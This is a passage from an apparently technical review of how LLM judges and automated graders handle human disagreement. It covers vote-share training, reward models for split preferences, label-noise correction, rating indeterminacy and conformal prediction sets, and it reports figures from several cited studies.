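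Each of the top three teams overall built its vote shares from predictions for individual raters. The winner, Opt-ICL, fine-tuned a language model and then put as many of a rater's earlier labels as possible into the prompt. These examples greatly improved the results, while demographics such as the rater's age and gender made almost no difference.

The approach's advantage was clearest when the same four people had labelled every item. On the paraphrase data, where ratings ranged from −5 to 5, the best system's predicted distribution was on average 0.98 points away from the actual one, compared with 3.23 for a baseline that always gave the same prediction. The irony data came from 506 raters in nine languages. On this dataset, PromotionGo, a system trained directly on vote shares with no information about the raters, tied with Opt-ICL for first place. Individual labels in this dataset were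 also hard to predict. Opt-ICL was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label.

Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for new raters. A grader that has learned the habits of four raters can predict how they will split, but other raters may split differently.

### Vote shares from LLM judges

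When an LLM judge is asked for a score from 1 to 9, it already assigns a probability to each possible score, but the text it returns usually shows only the most likely one. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the rest of the distribution is useful. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and another answer a 7 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1. The most likely score is 7 for both, so the answers tie, but their average scores are 7.4 and 6.9.

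Wang and colleagues used four models from 2024 and two sets of human preferences. Taking the average was more accurate than taking the top score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time, averaging raised accuracy on the RewardBench dataset from 84.0% to 88.0%. Most of the improvement came from breaking ties.

Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring often made the results worse. Once the judge has written an argument for a score, it puts nearly all its probability on that score. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, averaged 0.10 without an explanation and 0.04 with one. When Wang and colleagues used the average score, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons.

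These results show that the spread of a judge's scores helps identify the better answer, but not that the spread matches human disagreement. Without further training, it usually doesn't. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured a KL divergence of 1.75 between GPT-4o's probabilities and the human votes on SNLI, which is worse than giving 99% probability to an answer that 60% of people chose over the alternative.

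Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on vote shares, in work later published at the NeurIPS conference as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*. They combined the soft-label loss with the majority-label loss, using a weight $\alpha$:

$$
L = \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi \,\|\, f) + (1-\alpha)\,(-\log f_{\text{maj}}) .
$$

This is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two targets. At $\alpha = 0.8$, which worked best, the optimal prediction for a 60/40 item is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.68. Chen and colleagues accepted this shift towards the majority label because it made training more stable.

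They also allowed for the small number of votes. At each step, the method searches near the observed shares for the distribution that the model currently predicts worst, and trains on that one. The KL divergences for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two models, were:

| Training | SNLI | MNLI | SummEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.08 | 1.77 | 4.94 | 3.36 |
| Majority labels | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
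| Vote shares | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Accuracy was about the same with either target. The improvement over majority labels was smallest on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Some of these comparisons have only one human vote, so their vote share and majority label are identical. Removing the search for the worst nearby distribution had the largest effect on MT-Bench, where the KL divergence rose from 0.68 to 0.83, about the same as with majority labels. On SummEval, which contains ratings of news summaries, it rose from 0.52 to 0.64.

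Developers may not need to retrain the judge to get most of this benefit. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) compared several methods on 14 benchmarks using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for a perfect match with the human vote shares and at most 0.83. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.565 with no correction and 0.338 after fine-tuning with Chen and colleagues' method. A learned mapping from the judge's output probabilities to the vote shares reached 0.377, about five-sixths of the improvement from fine-tuning. The paper's own method, which makes small learned changes to the model's internal activations, reached 0.352.

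They also adapted the loss to numerical ratings. Cross-entropy ignores the order of the labels, so when a rater gives a 5, it penalizes probability on 4 as much as probability on 1. The ranked probability score compares cumulative shares, such as the share of ratings at or below 3. Predicting the vote distribution still minimizes this loss, but it penalizes near misses less than distant ones. Using it in place of cross-entropy reduced the average distance on the eleven benchmarks with ordered ratings from 0.389 to 0.370.

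All of these corrections require human votes on the task being graded. In preliminary tests, Lyu and colleagues found that what their method learned on one benchmark carried over poorly to others. A developer who adds a new grading criterion should therefore expect to collect several human ratings per item for that criterion.

### Reward models and split preferences

The analysis that found disagreement in over 30% of examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 was the work of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, who also tested what reward models learn from such data. The standard design, known as Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a single reward $r$ and predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

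$$
P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} .
$$

A reward gap of 0.41 corresponds to a 60/40 split, so the model can represent disagreement. But a gap of zero could mean that all raters find the two answers equally good, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether small reward gaps identified the pairs on which some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels had an AUROC of 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every rater's label gave 0.44 and 0.49. This did not help because the model's output could not represent this kind of disagreement.

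One grader trained on vote shares predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer's reward. It treats the gap between two answers' rewards as normally distributed across raters. A gap between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference. Suppose two answers have the same mean reward. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, the grader predicts 68% ties and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 45% strong preferences, divided equally between the two answers. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to match these predictions to the raters' votes.

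This model was as accurate as Bradley–Terry at predicting which answer people preferred, and its AUROC for finding divided pairs rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A version that predicted the full distribution of 1-to-5 ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, with slightly lower accuracy. An AUROC of 0.65 is low for deciding when to abstain, because the model would rank a pair that people agree on as more divisive than a divided pair about a third of the time.

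The ratings model may be good enough to find the worst cases. Zhang and colleagues used it to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on an LLM judge, and read the fifty it predicted would be most divisive. In 42% of them, some chatbots had complied with a request and others had refused. The LLM judge always preferred the chatbot that complied. Dropping these prompts from the benchmark would be a form of abstention.

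Later methods have not solved the problem. Lyu and colleagues tested their method on 14 benchmarks in 2026. The largest remaining distance from the human votes was on HelpSteer3's preferences between coding answers, where the method reduced it only from 0.641 to 0.546.

### When some of the votes are mistakes

Singh and colleagues argue that the vote distribution is the correct training target when annotators legitimately disagree. But votes also include annotators' mistakes, and a grader trained on vote shares learns to predict those too.

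Suppose there are two labels, a share $p$ of careful raters would choose A, and each recorded vote has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being flipped by mistake. The expected share of recorded votes for A is

$$
s = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p .
$$

If the true share is $p = 0.80$ and 10% of votes are flipped, the observed share is $s = 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74$. Flips always move the share towards one half, so a grader trained on these votes will overestimate disagreement. A true share of 0.85 appears as 0.78, and a grader with a threshold of 0.8 would abstain on an item it should rate. One advantage of majority labels is that the majority of a large panel stays the same as long as fewer than half the votes are flipped.

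Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$
p = \frac{s - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon} .
$$

For the example, (0.74 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.80. The formula needs the error rate, which can't be worked out from the votes on an item because the recorded share depends on both the true share and the error rate. A recorded share of 0.74 could come from a true share of 0.74 with no mistakes, 0.80 with 10% of votes flipped, or 0.90 with 20% flipped. Dawid and Skene's method doesn't solve this, because it treats real disagreement as error. Operators can estimate the error rate from items with an obvious answer, like those that Nie and colleagues used to screen their raters. Raters may make more mistakes on difficult items, though, which would make this estimate too low.

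Even with a known error rate, a few votes say little about a single item. The standard error of the corrected share is

$$
\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{m}} ,
$$

which in the example is 0.32 for three votes, 0.25 for five and 0.05 for a hundred. The correction makes this margin a quarter wider than it would be for the raw share. It can also give impossible answers. Five unanimous votes for A, which would occur 22% of the time here, give a corrected share of 1.125.

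The correction works better on the grader's predictions than on individual items. If the grader has learned from thousands of items, much of the sampling error averages out, and its prediction of 0.74 may be a good estimate of the recorded share. Applying the formula to that prediction gives 0.80. The formula still needs the correct error rate, which more items with the same kind of mistakes won't reveal.

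### Unfamiliar items

The soft-label loss controls a grader's predictions only on items that resemble its training data. Suppose developers train a politeness grader on workplace emails and then give it an eighteenth-century letter. Its probabilities must still add up to 1, so a prediction of 50/50 could mean either that the letter resembles emails that divided the raters or that the grader has learned nothing relevant to it. The grader could also output 95% for "polite" without having learned anything relevant.

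A single set of predicted vote shares can't distinguish these cases. Inoshita and Ueno used a common measure of a model's ignorance, which is how much the predictions of several versions of the model differ. With only one version there is nothing to compare, so the measure is zero for every item, including the letter. Soft labels can teach a grader where people disagree, but an operator needs another signal to tell when the grader is guessing.

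## When a rater of toxic comments finds two answers reasonable

Suppose a rater has to mark the comment "OK boomer" as toxic or not toxic. The instructions define a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make someone leave a discussion. The rater might find either answer reasonable, because the comment is dismissive but mild. The form accepts only one answer, so if the rater picks "not toxic", the data look the same as if the rater had thought "toxic" was plainly wrong.

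*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater finds more than one answer reasonable. Forced choice asks the rater for exactly one answer, while a response set includes every answer the rater finds reasonable, which here could be "toxic", "not toxic" or both. The vote shares in ChaosNLI come from forced choice, so even a hundred votes on an item don't show how many raters would have accepted a second answer.

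### Two pools with the same votes

Two pools of raters could judge the same comment. In the split pool, each rater finds only one answer reasonable. In the flexible pool, most raters find both reasonable, and when the form allows only one answer, half of them choose each.

| Pool | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Answer "toxic" when forced | Accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
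| Split | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Flexible | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 70% |

A grader trained on vote shares would learn to predict 40% for both pools, and more votes would only make that figure more precise. But the right decision can differ between the pools. A website might remove any comment if at least half of its raters consider "toxic" a reasonable answer. It would remove the comment if the flexible pool rated it and keep it if the split pool did. Guerdan and colleagues write this cutoff as $\tau$ and treat it as a policy choice for whoever runs the evaluation.

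The decision to abstain can differ too. Suppose a grader should give an answer that a randomly chosen rater would accept, and a review is a fifth as bad as an error. Under the simple form of Chow's rule, the grader should abstain when its answer has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. In the flexible pool, 90% of raters accept "not toxic", so the chance is 10% and the grader should give that answer. In the split pool the chance is 40%, so it should abstain. A grader that knows only the forced answers would abstain in both cases.

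### How a response set becomes a single answer

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues describe the path from a rater's opinion to the recorded vote. It starts with the response set that the rater would consistently give when working carefully. Carelessness may change that set, for example if the rater overlooks an answer. The rater then selects one option from whatever set remains. For a single item, the model is

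$$
O = F\,E\,\theta^{*} .
$$

Here $\theta^{*}$ lists the share of raters with each careful response set, and $O$ lists the share of forced answers for each option. Each entry of the error matrix $E$ is the probability that a rater with a given careful set ends up with a particular set, either the same or different. Each entry of the selection matrix $F$ is the probability that a rater with a given set picks a given option.

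For the flexible pool with no mistakes, $E$ changes nothing and the calculation is

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.3 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} .
$$

Suppose a sixth of the raters who would accept both answers read too quickly and see only "not toxic". The shares become 10%, 40% and 50%, and the forced answers for "toxic" fall to 35%. The model separates label noise, represented by $E$, from the effect of the form, represented by $F$. It assumes that both matrices are the same for every rater, although in practice one person may always answer "toxic" when torn and another never.

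It is harder to work backwards from the votes to the answers raters accept. Suppose 40% of the raters in a pool vote "toxic", a share $b$ accept both answers, and half of those pick each one. Then the share who accept only "toxic" is $0.4 - b/2$. Any $b$ from 0 to 0.8 fits the votes, so the total share who accept "toxic" could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. If nobody knows how raters who accept both answers choose between them, it could be as high as 100%.

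Guerdan and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Even without rater error, forced answers determine the share of each response set only if the task has a separate option for every possible set. They call such a task fully specified. A yes/no question becomes fully specified if it has a third option, "both are reasonable", and the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever they would accept both answers.

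The number of possible response sets grows quickly with the number of labels. Three labels have seven sets, and a five-point scale has 31. SummEval uses a five-point scale but has only eight ratings per summary, too few for stable estimates over 31 sets, so the researchers reduced the scale to two labels by counting 4 and 5 as positive.

Someone who already has forced answers can instead collect a small number of paired ratings, in which a rater gives both a forced answer and a response set. The notes published with the researchers' code suggest that about 100 pairs are enough for a reasonable reconstruction. The pairs show how often a rater who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". If that probability is $\beta$ and a share $s$ of raters answered "toxic", the share who accept "toxic" is

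$$
s + \beta(1-s) .
$$

In the flexible pool $\beta$ is 0.5, which gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. In the split pool $\beta$ is 0, which gives 0.4. But the method uses one $\beta$ for all items. If half the items were like the flexible pool and half like the split pool, the average $\beta$ would be 0.25 and the estimate for every item would be 0.55, which is wrong for both kinds. A website with a cutoff of 0.5 would then remove them all.

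### How forced choice can favour the wrong judge

Developers usually check an LLM judge by measuring how often it matches the majority label. Like a human rater, the judge may find two answers reasonable but have to pick one, and it may not choose between them the way people do. The next table compares the flexible pool with two imaginary judges, each of which rates the comment many times.

| | Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | Answer "toxic" when forced | Accept "toxic" |
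|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible pool | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge X | 10% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 70% |
| Judge Y | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Judge X finds the same answers reasonable as the raters do, but always answers "not toxic" when both seem reasonable. Judge Y never accepts both. When they must choose one answer, Judge Y matches the raters perfectly and Judge X has a KL divergence of 0.31. However, at a cutoff of one half, Judge X would correctly remove a comment that 70% of the raters could reasonably call toxic, while Judge Y would leave it up.

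The researchers recommend comparing response sets directly. For each option, they take the share of human raters who accept it and the share of ratings in which the judge accepts it, and square the difference. The average of these squares, the mean squared error, is 0 for Judge X and 0.09 for Judge Y.

To find out when this matters, Guerdan and colleagues simulated 50 judges rating 100 items. They drew the human response sets at random and created each judge by adding a different amount of noise to them. Then they selected judges with various agreement measures and checked whether the selected judge's decisions matched the raters' decisions. All the measures worked about equally well when the task was fully specified, and also when people and judges leaned the same way on items with several reasonable answers. When they leaned in opposite directions, the measures based on majority labels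 selected poor judges.

Adding the missing options also reduced the number of ratings needed to select a judge. One rating per item on a fully specified task worked as well as three per item on a task with missing options.

Mistakes by raters had less effect than forced choice, even when 30% of the response sets were wrong. This result may not hold for real judges. The simulated judges were distinguished by noise that was unrelated to the raters' mistakes, so the mistakes rarely favoured one judge over another. A real judge fine-tuned on careless labels might reproduce the same errors and look better as a result.

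### The Civil Comments study

The earlier version of the paper also tested five real models as judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that crowd workers rated for toxicity. The dataset has only forced answers, so the researchers did not know how many raters would have accepted a second answer. They therefore tried several values of $\beta$, which here is the probability that a rater who did not choose a toxic label would still have accepted "toxic". A comment counted as toxic if at least half of raters would accept that label.

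The table gives the share of comments on which each judge made the same decision as the raters. The second and third columns show the judges that two agreement measures would have selected.

| $\beta$ | Selected by match with the majority label | Selected by mean squared error on response sets | Best available judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% | Mistral Small, 6% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 61% |
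| 0.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 68% | Mistral Small, 52% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 68% |
| 0.3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 55% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 79% | Mistral Small, 84% |
| 0.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 42% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% | Mistral Small, 100% |

The majority label selected the best judge when few raters would have accepted a second answer and a poor one when many would have. The response-set measure did the reverse. At $\beta = 0$ it selected a judge that was wrong about almost every comment, because mean squared error, like total variation distance, does not depend on which side of a cutoff the shares fall.

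Mistral Small's perfect score doesn't show that it can distinguish the comments people find toxic from the ones they don't. Raising $\beta$ can only move comments from "not toxic" to "toxic" in the human data. Since Mistral Small went from matching 6% of the decisions to matching all of them, it must have labelled at least 94% of the comments toxic. At $\beta = 0.4$, a comment counts as toxic once a sixth of raters have called it toxic, and a program that always answered "toxic" would have done about as well on this sample. The study is still good evidence that the choice of judge depends on $\beta$.

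### Eleven tasks and nine models

The final version, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Besides toxicity, the tasks include natural language inference, the quality of news summaries, factual accuracy and chatbot replies. Judges selected by standard validation with forced answers performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In one comparison in the notes with the code, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge, but forced-choice validation ranked it fourth.

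The 31% is the largest gap the researchers found, not the average, and it depends on assumed values of $\beta$ for the human raters, whose response sets nobody collected. For the toxicity task, the researchers also assumed that some raters who answered "not toxic" would accept "toxic" as well, but that none who answered "toxic" would accept "not toxic". They applied the same $\beta$ to every comment in a task, whether it was a mild joke or a recipe.

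The evidence about the judges is more direct, because the researchers asked each model for both a forced answer and a response set. Judges varied on the same task in how often they would also accept the answer they had not picked, and the same judge varied between tasks. Since the judges differ this much, they can't all resolve these cases the way people do. How far people are from any particular judge has not been measured, but a study that collected human response sets on these tasks would settle it.

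Guerdan and colleagues recommend that anyone limited to existing forced answers use Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare vote shares instead of matching majority labels. This makes better use of the votes but can't recover the response sets, so Judge Y would still look better than Judge X.

### Separate options for "both" and "I don't know"

A rater who has never seen the expression "OK boomer" is uncertain because they don't know what it means, and someone familiar with the phrase could help. A rater who understands it and finds both answers reasonable has learned that the instructions don't settle how to label the comment. An expert would probably accept both answers too, so instead of passing the comment to one, the operator could rewrite the instructions, apply a cutoff such as $\tau$, or allow either answer.

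An automated grader also needs separate options for "both answers are reasonable" and "unsure". If it can answer only "toxic", "not toxic" or "unsure", its operator can't tell which items to escalate. Combining the two options also defeats the purpose of a fully specified task, because if 30% of raters choose "unsure", the share who would accept both answers could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

This problem is worse in the Civil Comments study's data. Raters could answer "hard to say", but the data Guerdan and colleagues used combine those answers with "not toxic". Some raters counted as rejecting the toxic labels may therefore have had no view, and $\beta$ treats them the same as raters who were sure the comment was harmless.

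LLM judges, too, often have only one way to abstain. In *llm as judge both ways* (2025), a blog post about rating furniture search results, an engineer let a judge answer "I don't know" when comparing two products. The judge's labels became more accurate, but it labelled far fewer pairs. In one example, the judge compares a salon chair with a cotton-covered chair as results for "leather chairs". The salon chair's title doesn't mention its material. An "I don't know" could mean that the judge needs to know the material, which the full product page might list, or that the two chairs are equally poor results, in which case more information wouldn't help.

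Giving a judge the options "both" and "I don't know" doesn't ensure that it will use them correctly. Its choice between them could be as unreliable as the stated confidence that Jung and colleagues got from GPT-4-turbo. An operator can check "both" against human response sets, and can check "I don't know" by seeing whether more context or a stronger model improves the answers.

### Comparing the judge with individual people

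Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, also avoid assuming that each item has one correct label, but they ask instead whether a researcher can replace human annotators with an LLM judge. Their test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items that they have labelled.

The test sets aside each annotator in turn and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does. Suppose one of four annotators calls a comment toxic and the other three don't. If the judge answers "not toxic", it meets this standard whichever annotator is set aside. If it answers "toxic", it ties with the annotator who gave the same answer and does worse than the other three. Averaging over items and annotators gives the average advantage probability, which is the chance that the judge's label is at least as good as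 a randomly chosen annotator's. For this comment, it is 100% if the judge answers "not toxic" and 25% if it answers "toxic".

Whether the judge passes depends on a statistical test that also allows for its lower cost. The test gives researchers a yes-or-no decision, which an agreement score such as 0.6 does not. Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets, with between 3 and 13 annotators each. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one kind of prompt. That standard is lenient, because trying more combinations makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A researcher who picks a judge this way should test it again on new items.

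The alternative annotator test assumes that the annotators are good enough to be worth matching. When they disagree a lot, matching them is easy. A judge could pass the test on the TASTE proposals without being able to evaluate research, because the researchers' initial agreement with one another was close to chance. Calderon and colleagues offer variants that weight annotators by quality or compare the judge with a single expert, which help if some annotators are known to be better than others.

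In its ordinary single-label form, the test also treats a forced answer as the rater's full opinion. It would score a judge the same way on the split pool and the flexible pool, and it would rank Judge Y above Judge X if people and judges consistently resolved such comments differently. Guerdan and colleagues' method can separate these cases, but it requires either response sets from the raters or a believable value of $\beta$, and someone has to choose $\tau$. The method ranks judges but doesn't establish that the best one is good enough to replace a person.

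A researcher could ask at least three annotators to mark every answer they find reasonable, then run the alternative annotator test on these response sets instead of on single answers. The test would then no longer penalize a judge for choosing a different answer from an annotator when both answers were reasonable. Passing would still reflect the judge's average performance over all the items, so the operator would need a separate estimate for each item to decide when the judge should abstain.

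## Giving a range of ratings instead of a single one

An automated grader that is uncertain between a 3 and a 4 can report both. This is partial abstention, because the grader rules out some ratings without choosing among the rest. On a 1-to-5 scale, a set with one rating is an ordinary rating, and a set with all five is a full abstention. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for constructing these sets so that a chosen share of them, such as 90%, contain the human rating. It works with any grader and needs only a calibration set of examples with human ratings.

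### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose an LLM judge assigns a probability to each possible rating of a summary, and its operator wants sets of ratings that contain the human rating 80% of the time. The operator has nine summaries that a person has already rated.

The operator first scores each of the nine as 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the human rating, so a higher score means a worse prediction. Suppose the scores, in increasing order, are 0.30, 0.38, 0.45, 0.52, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.78 and 0.92.

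The cut-off is a quantile of these scores. With $n$ calibration items and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, it is the score in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$. Here the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the cut-off is the eighth score, 0.78.

For a new summary, the operator works out the score that each of the five ratings would have and keeps those at or below 0.78. These are the ratings to which the judge gives a probability of at least 0.22:

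| Judge's probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 | Ratings kept |
|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.12, 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.02, 0.08, 0.25, 0.45, 0.20 | 3 and 4 |
| 0.05, 0.23, 0.25, 0.24, 0.23 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |

If the new summary comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The set contains the human rating whenever that score is among the eight lowest, which happens 80% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the judge is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor judge produces larger sets. But the new items must resemble the calibration items, so the guarantee doesn't extend to legal summaries if the cut-off was chosen using news summaries.

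The method's conformal coverage is the share of sets that contain the human rating. This differs from a grader's coverage, which is the share of items it rates.

### What majority labels guarantee

The guarantee applies only to the kind of label in the calibration set. Suppose raters split 60%, 30% and 10% among three labels on every item, and a grader predicts those shares exactly. If the calibration set holds majority labels, every score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so each prediction set contains only the majority label. That label matches a randomly chosen rater's label only 60% of the time, even if the operator asked for 90% coverage.

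Stutz, Roy and colleagues (*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, 2023) found the same problem in a dermatology dataset. It has 1,949 test cases, each with up to six photographs, and 419 possible skin conditions. Confirming a patient's condition would often require invasive tests, so the labels come from dermatologists, who each ranked the plausible conditions, with ties allowed.

The lists are combined by adding up weights. A condition gets 1 for each first place, 1/2 for each second place and so on, and tied conditions split the weight for their place equally. Suppose one dermatologist puts eczema first and psoriasis second, and another ties psoriasis and ringworm for first. The totals are 1 for eczema, 1 for psoriasis and 0.5 for ringworm, which rescale to 40%, 40% and 20%.

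Stutz and colleagues first calibrated conformal prediction sets to include the condition with the largest weight in 73% of cases. The sets met that target, but they included a condition drawn at random according to the dermatologists' weights only 62% of the time. In one case, the set could leave out melanoma even though dermatologists had listed it.

### Sampling labels from the experts' opinions

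Their remedy, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, replaces the top label of each calibration case with labels drawn at random in proportion to the weights. In the 60/30/10 example, about 60% of the calibration scores would be 0.4, 30% would be 0.7 and 10% would be 0.9. With a target of 80%, the cut-off becomes 0.7. The sets then contain the two most popular labels, which include a random rater's label 90% of the time.

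Drawing one label per case keeps the full guarantee, but the cut-off then depends on which labels happen to be drawn, especially when the calibration set is small. Drawing several labels per case makes the cut-off more stable. With ten draws per case, average conformal coverage on the dermatology data reached the 73% target, but the average set had to grow from 2.66 conditions to 4.57.

Repeated draws weaken the guarantee because the counting argument no longer works. With ten draws, the ranking contains ten labels from each calibration case and only one from the new case, so the new score can no longer be assumed equally likely to fall at any rank.

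The argument still works for each draw. In one draw, a candidate label's p-value is the share of the $n+1$ scores, including its own, that are at least as bad as its own. The ordinary method keeps every label with a p-value above $\alpha$, and the correct label's p-value is $\alpha$ or less with probability at most $\alpha$. Pooling the draws amounts to averaging the p-values, and the average can be $\alpha$ or less more often than any single p-value is.

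Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and there are two draws, each with a p-value spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the first p-value is below 0.2, the second is 0.2 minus the first; otherwise the two are equal. Each is at or below 0.1 in 10% of cases, but their average is at or below 0.1 in 20% of cases. An older theorem shows that averaging can at most double the rate in this way, so the guarantee is $1 - 2\alpha$, which is 80% for an operator who asks for 90%.

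Stutz and colleagues still got coverage of about $1-\alpha$ in their experiments. An operator who needs guaranteed coverage of 90% can set $\alpha$ to 0.05 or use their second method, which uses part of the calibration set to learn how the averaged p-values are distributed. This method almost restores the original guarantee, but coverage varies more from one calibration set to another.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, restored the full guarantee by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 when the candidate label is correct. Theirs divides the candidate's score $s$ by the average of that score and the $n$ calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

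$$
E = \frac{(n+1)\,s}{s + s_1 + \dots + s_n} .
$$

The mean of several e-values, like each e-value, has an expected value of at most 1, no matter how the draws depend on one another. By Markov's inequality, this mean reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Rejecting only the labels whose mean e-value reaches $1/\alpha$ therefore gives conformal coverage of at least $1-\alpha$.

Markov's inequality uses only the average score and ignores how the scores are spread, so a rule based on it rejects very few ratings. Gauthier and colleagues used the negative logarithm of the probability as the score. On the nine summaries in the earlier example, their rule would keep every rating with a probability above about 0.0001, compared with a cutoff of 0.22 for the ordinary method. Even with thousands of calibration items and the same average score, their cutoff would be only about 0.005.

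Gauthier and colleagues tested the method on 857 ambiguous images from CIFAR-10H. With a target of 70%, its conformal coverage was about 90%. Stutz and colleagues' older method came close to 70% with smaller sets. Halving $\alpha$ in the older method would also guarantee 70%, and Gauthier and colleagues estimate that it would give about 85% in practice. That makes the older method the better choice for most operators, although nobody has yet explained why its coverage is so much higher than it guarantees.

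Both methods cover the experts' opinions, which may not include the patient's actual disease. If every dermatologist overlooks a condition, it gets no weight, and calibration can't correct the omission. The sets also depend on the decision to give a second-ranked condition half the weight of a first-ranked one.

### Intervals from LLM judges

When ratings have an order, the set can be an interval, such as 3 to 4.5. In *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine conformal methods with three LLM judges: GPT-4o mini, Qwen2.5-72B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The judges rated summaries and step-by-step reasoning from 1 to 5, and the methods used the probabilities each judge gave to the five ratings. The methods used half of each dataset for calibration, with a coverage target of 90%.

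Sheng and colleagues then adjusted the ends of each interval to ratings that people could give. An interval from 2.2 to 3.9, for example, contains only one whole rating, 3. Widening it to 2 through 4 adds the ratings 2 and 4, and trimming it to 3 removes no whole ratings. Many intervals had only just missed the human rating, so the adjustment raised conformal coverage in nearly every test, while average widths hardly changed.

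R2CCP had the best balance of interval width and conformal coverage. It learns to predict the whole distribution of human scores from the judge's probabilities. The table shows the range of its results across the three judges after the adjustment. An interval covering the whole scale has a width of 4.

| What the judge rated | Average width | Conformal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: consistency with the article | 0.59–0.68 | 92% |
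| Summaries: fluency | 0.89–0.95 | 91–92% |
| Summaries: relevance | 1.97–1.99 | 93–94% |
| Summaries: coherence | 2.30–2.62 | 93% |
| Reasoning: e-SNLI (inference) | 1.55–1.80 | 90–92% |
| Reasoning: GSM8K (arithmetic) | 1.82–2.09 | 87–89% |
| Reasoning: DROP (reading) | 2.25–2.41 | 89–90% |
| Reasoning: CosmosQA (common sense) | 2.88–2.93 | 89–91% |

On CosmosQA, a typical interval covers nearly three quarters of the scale. It might run from 2 to 5, excluding only a rating of 1.

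Several other methods missed the target by a wide margin. Before the adjustment, CHR, for example, had conformal coverage of only 69% on DROP with GPT-4o mini. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the reasoning datasets, with about 200 items each, were too small. But a small calibration set should make conformal coverage more variable, not lower it on average, and they averaged over 30 random splits, so some step in these methods probably violated the conditions of the guarantee. An operator should therefore check conformal coverage on fresh human ratings, even when a theorem guarantees it.

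A narrow interval also doesn't prove that the judge is good. GPT-4o mini's own fluency ratings were off by about 2 points on average, yet its fluency intervals were only 0.91 wide because calibration corrected the judge's ratings. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) built sets around the judge's uncorrected ratings of 240 summaries from the same dataset. GPT-4o mini's fluency sets contained 4.99 of the five possible ratings on average. Gupta and Kumar point out that nearly all the summaries in this dataset are fluent. An interval near the top of the scale would probably be right for most of them even without a judge, and it wouldn't help an operator find the few bad ones.

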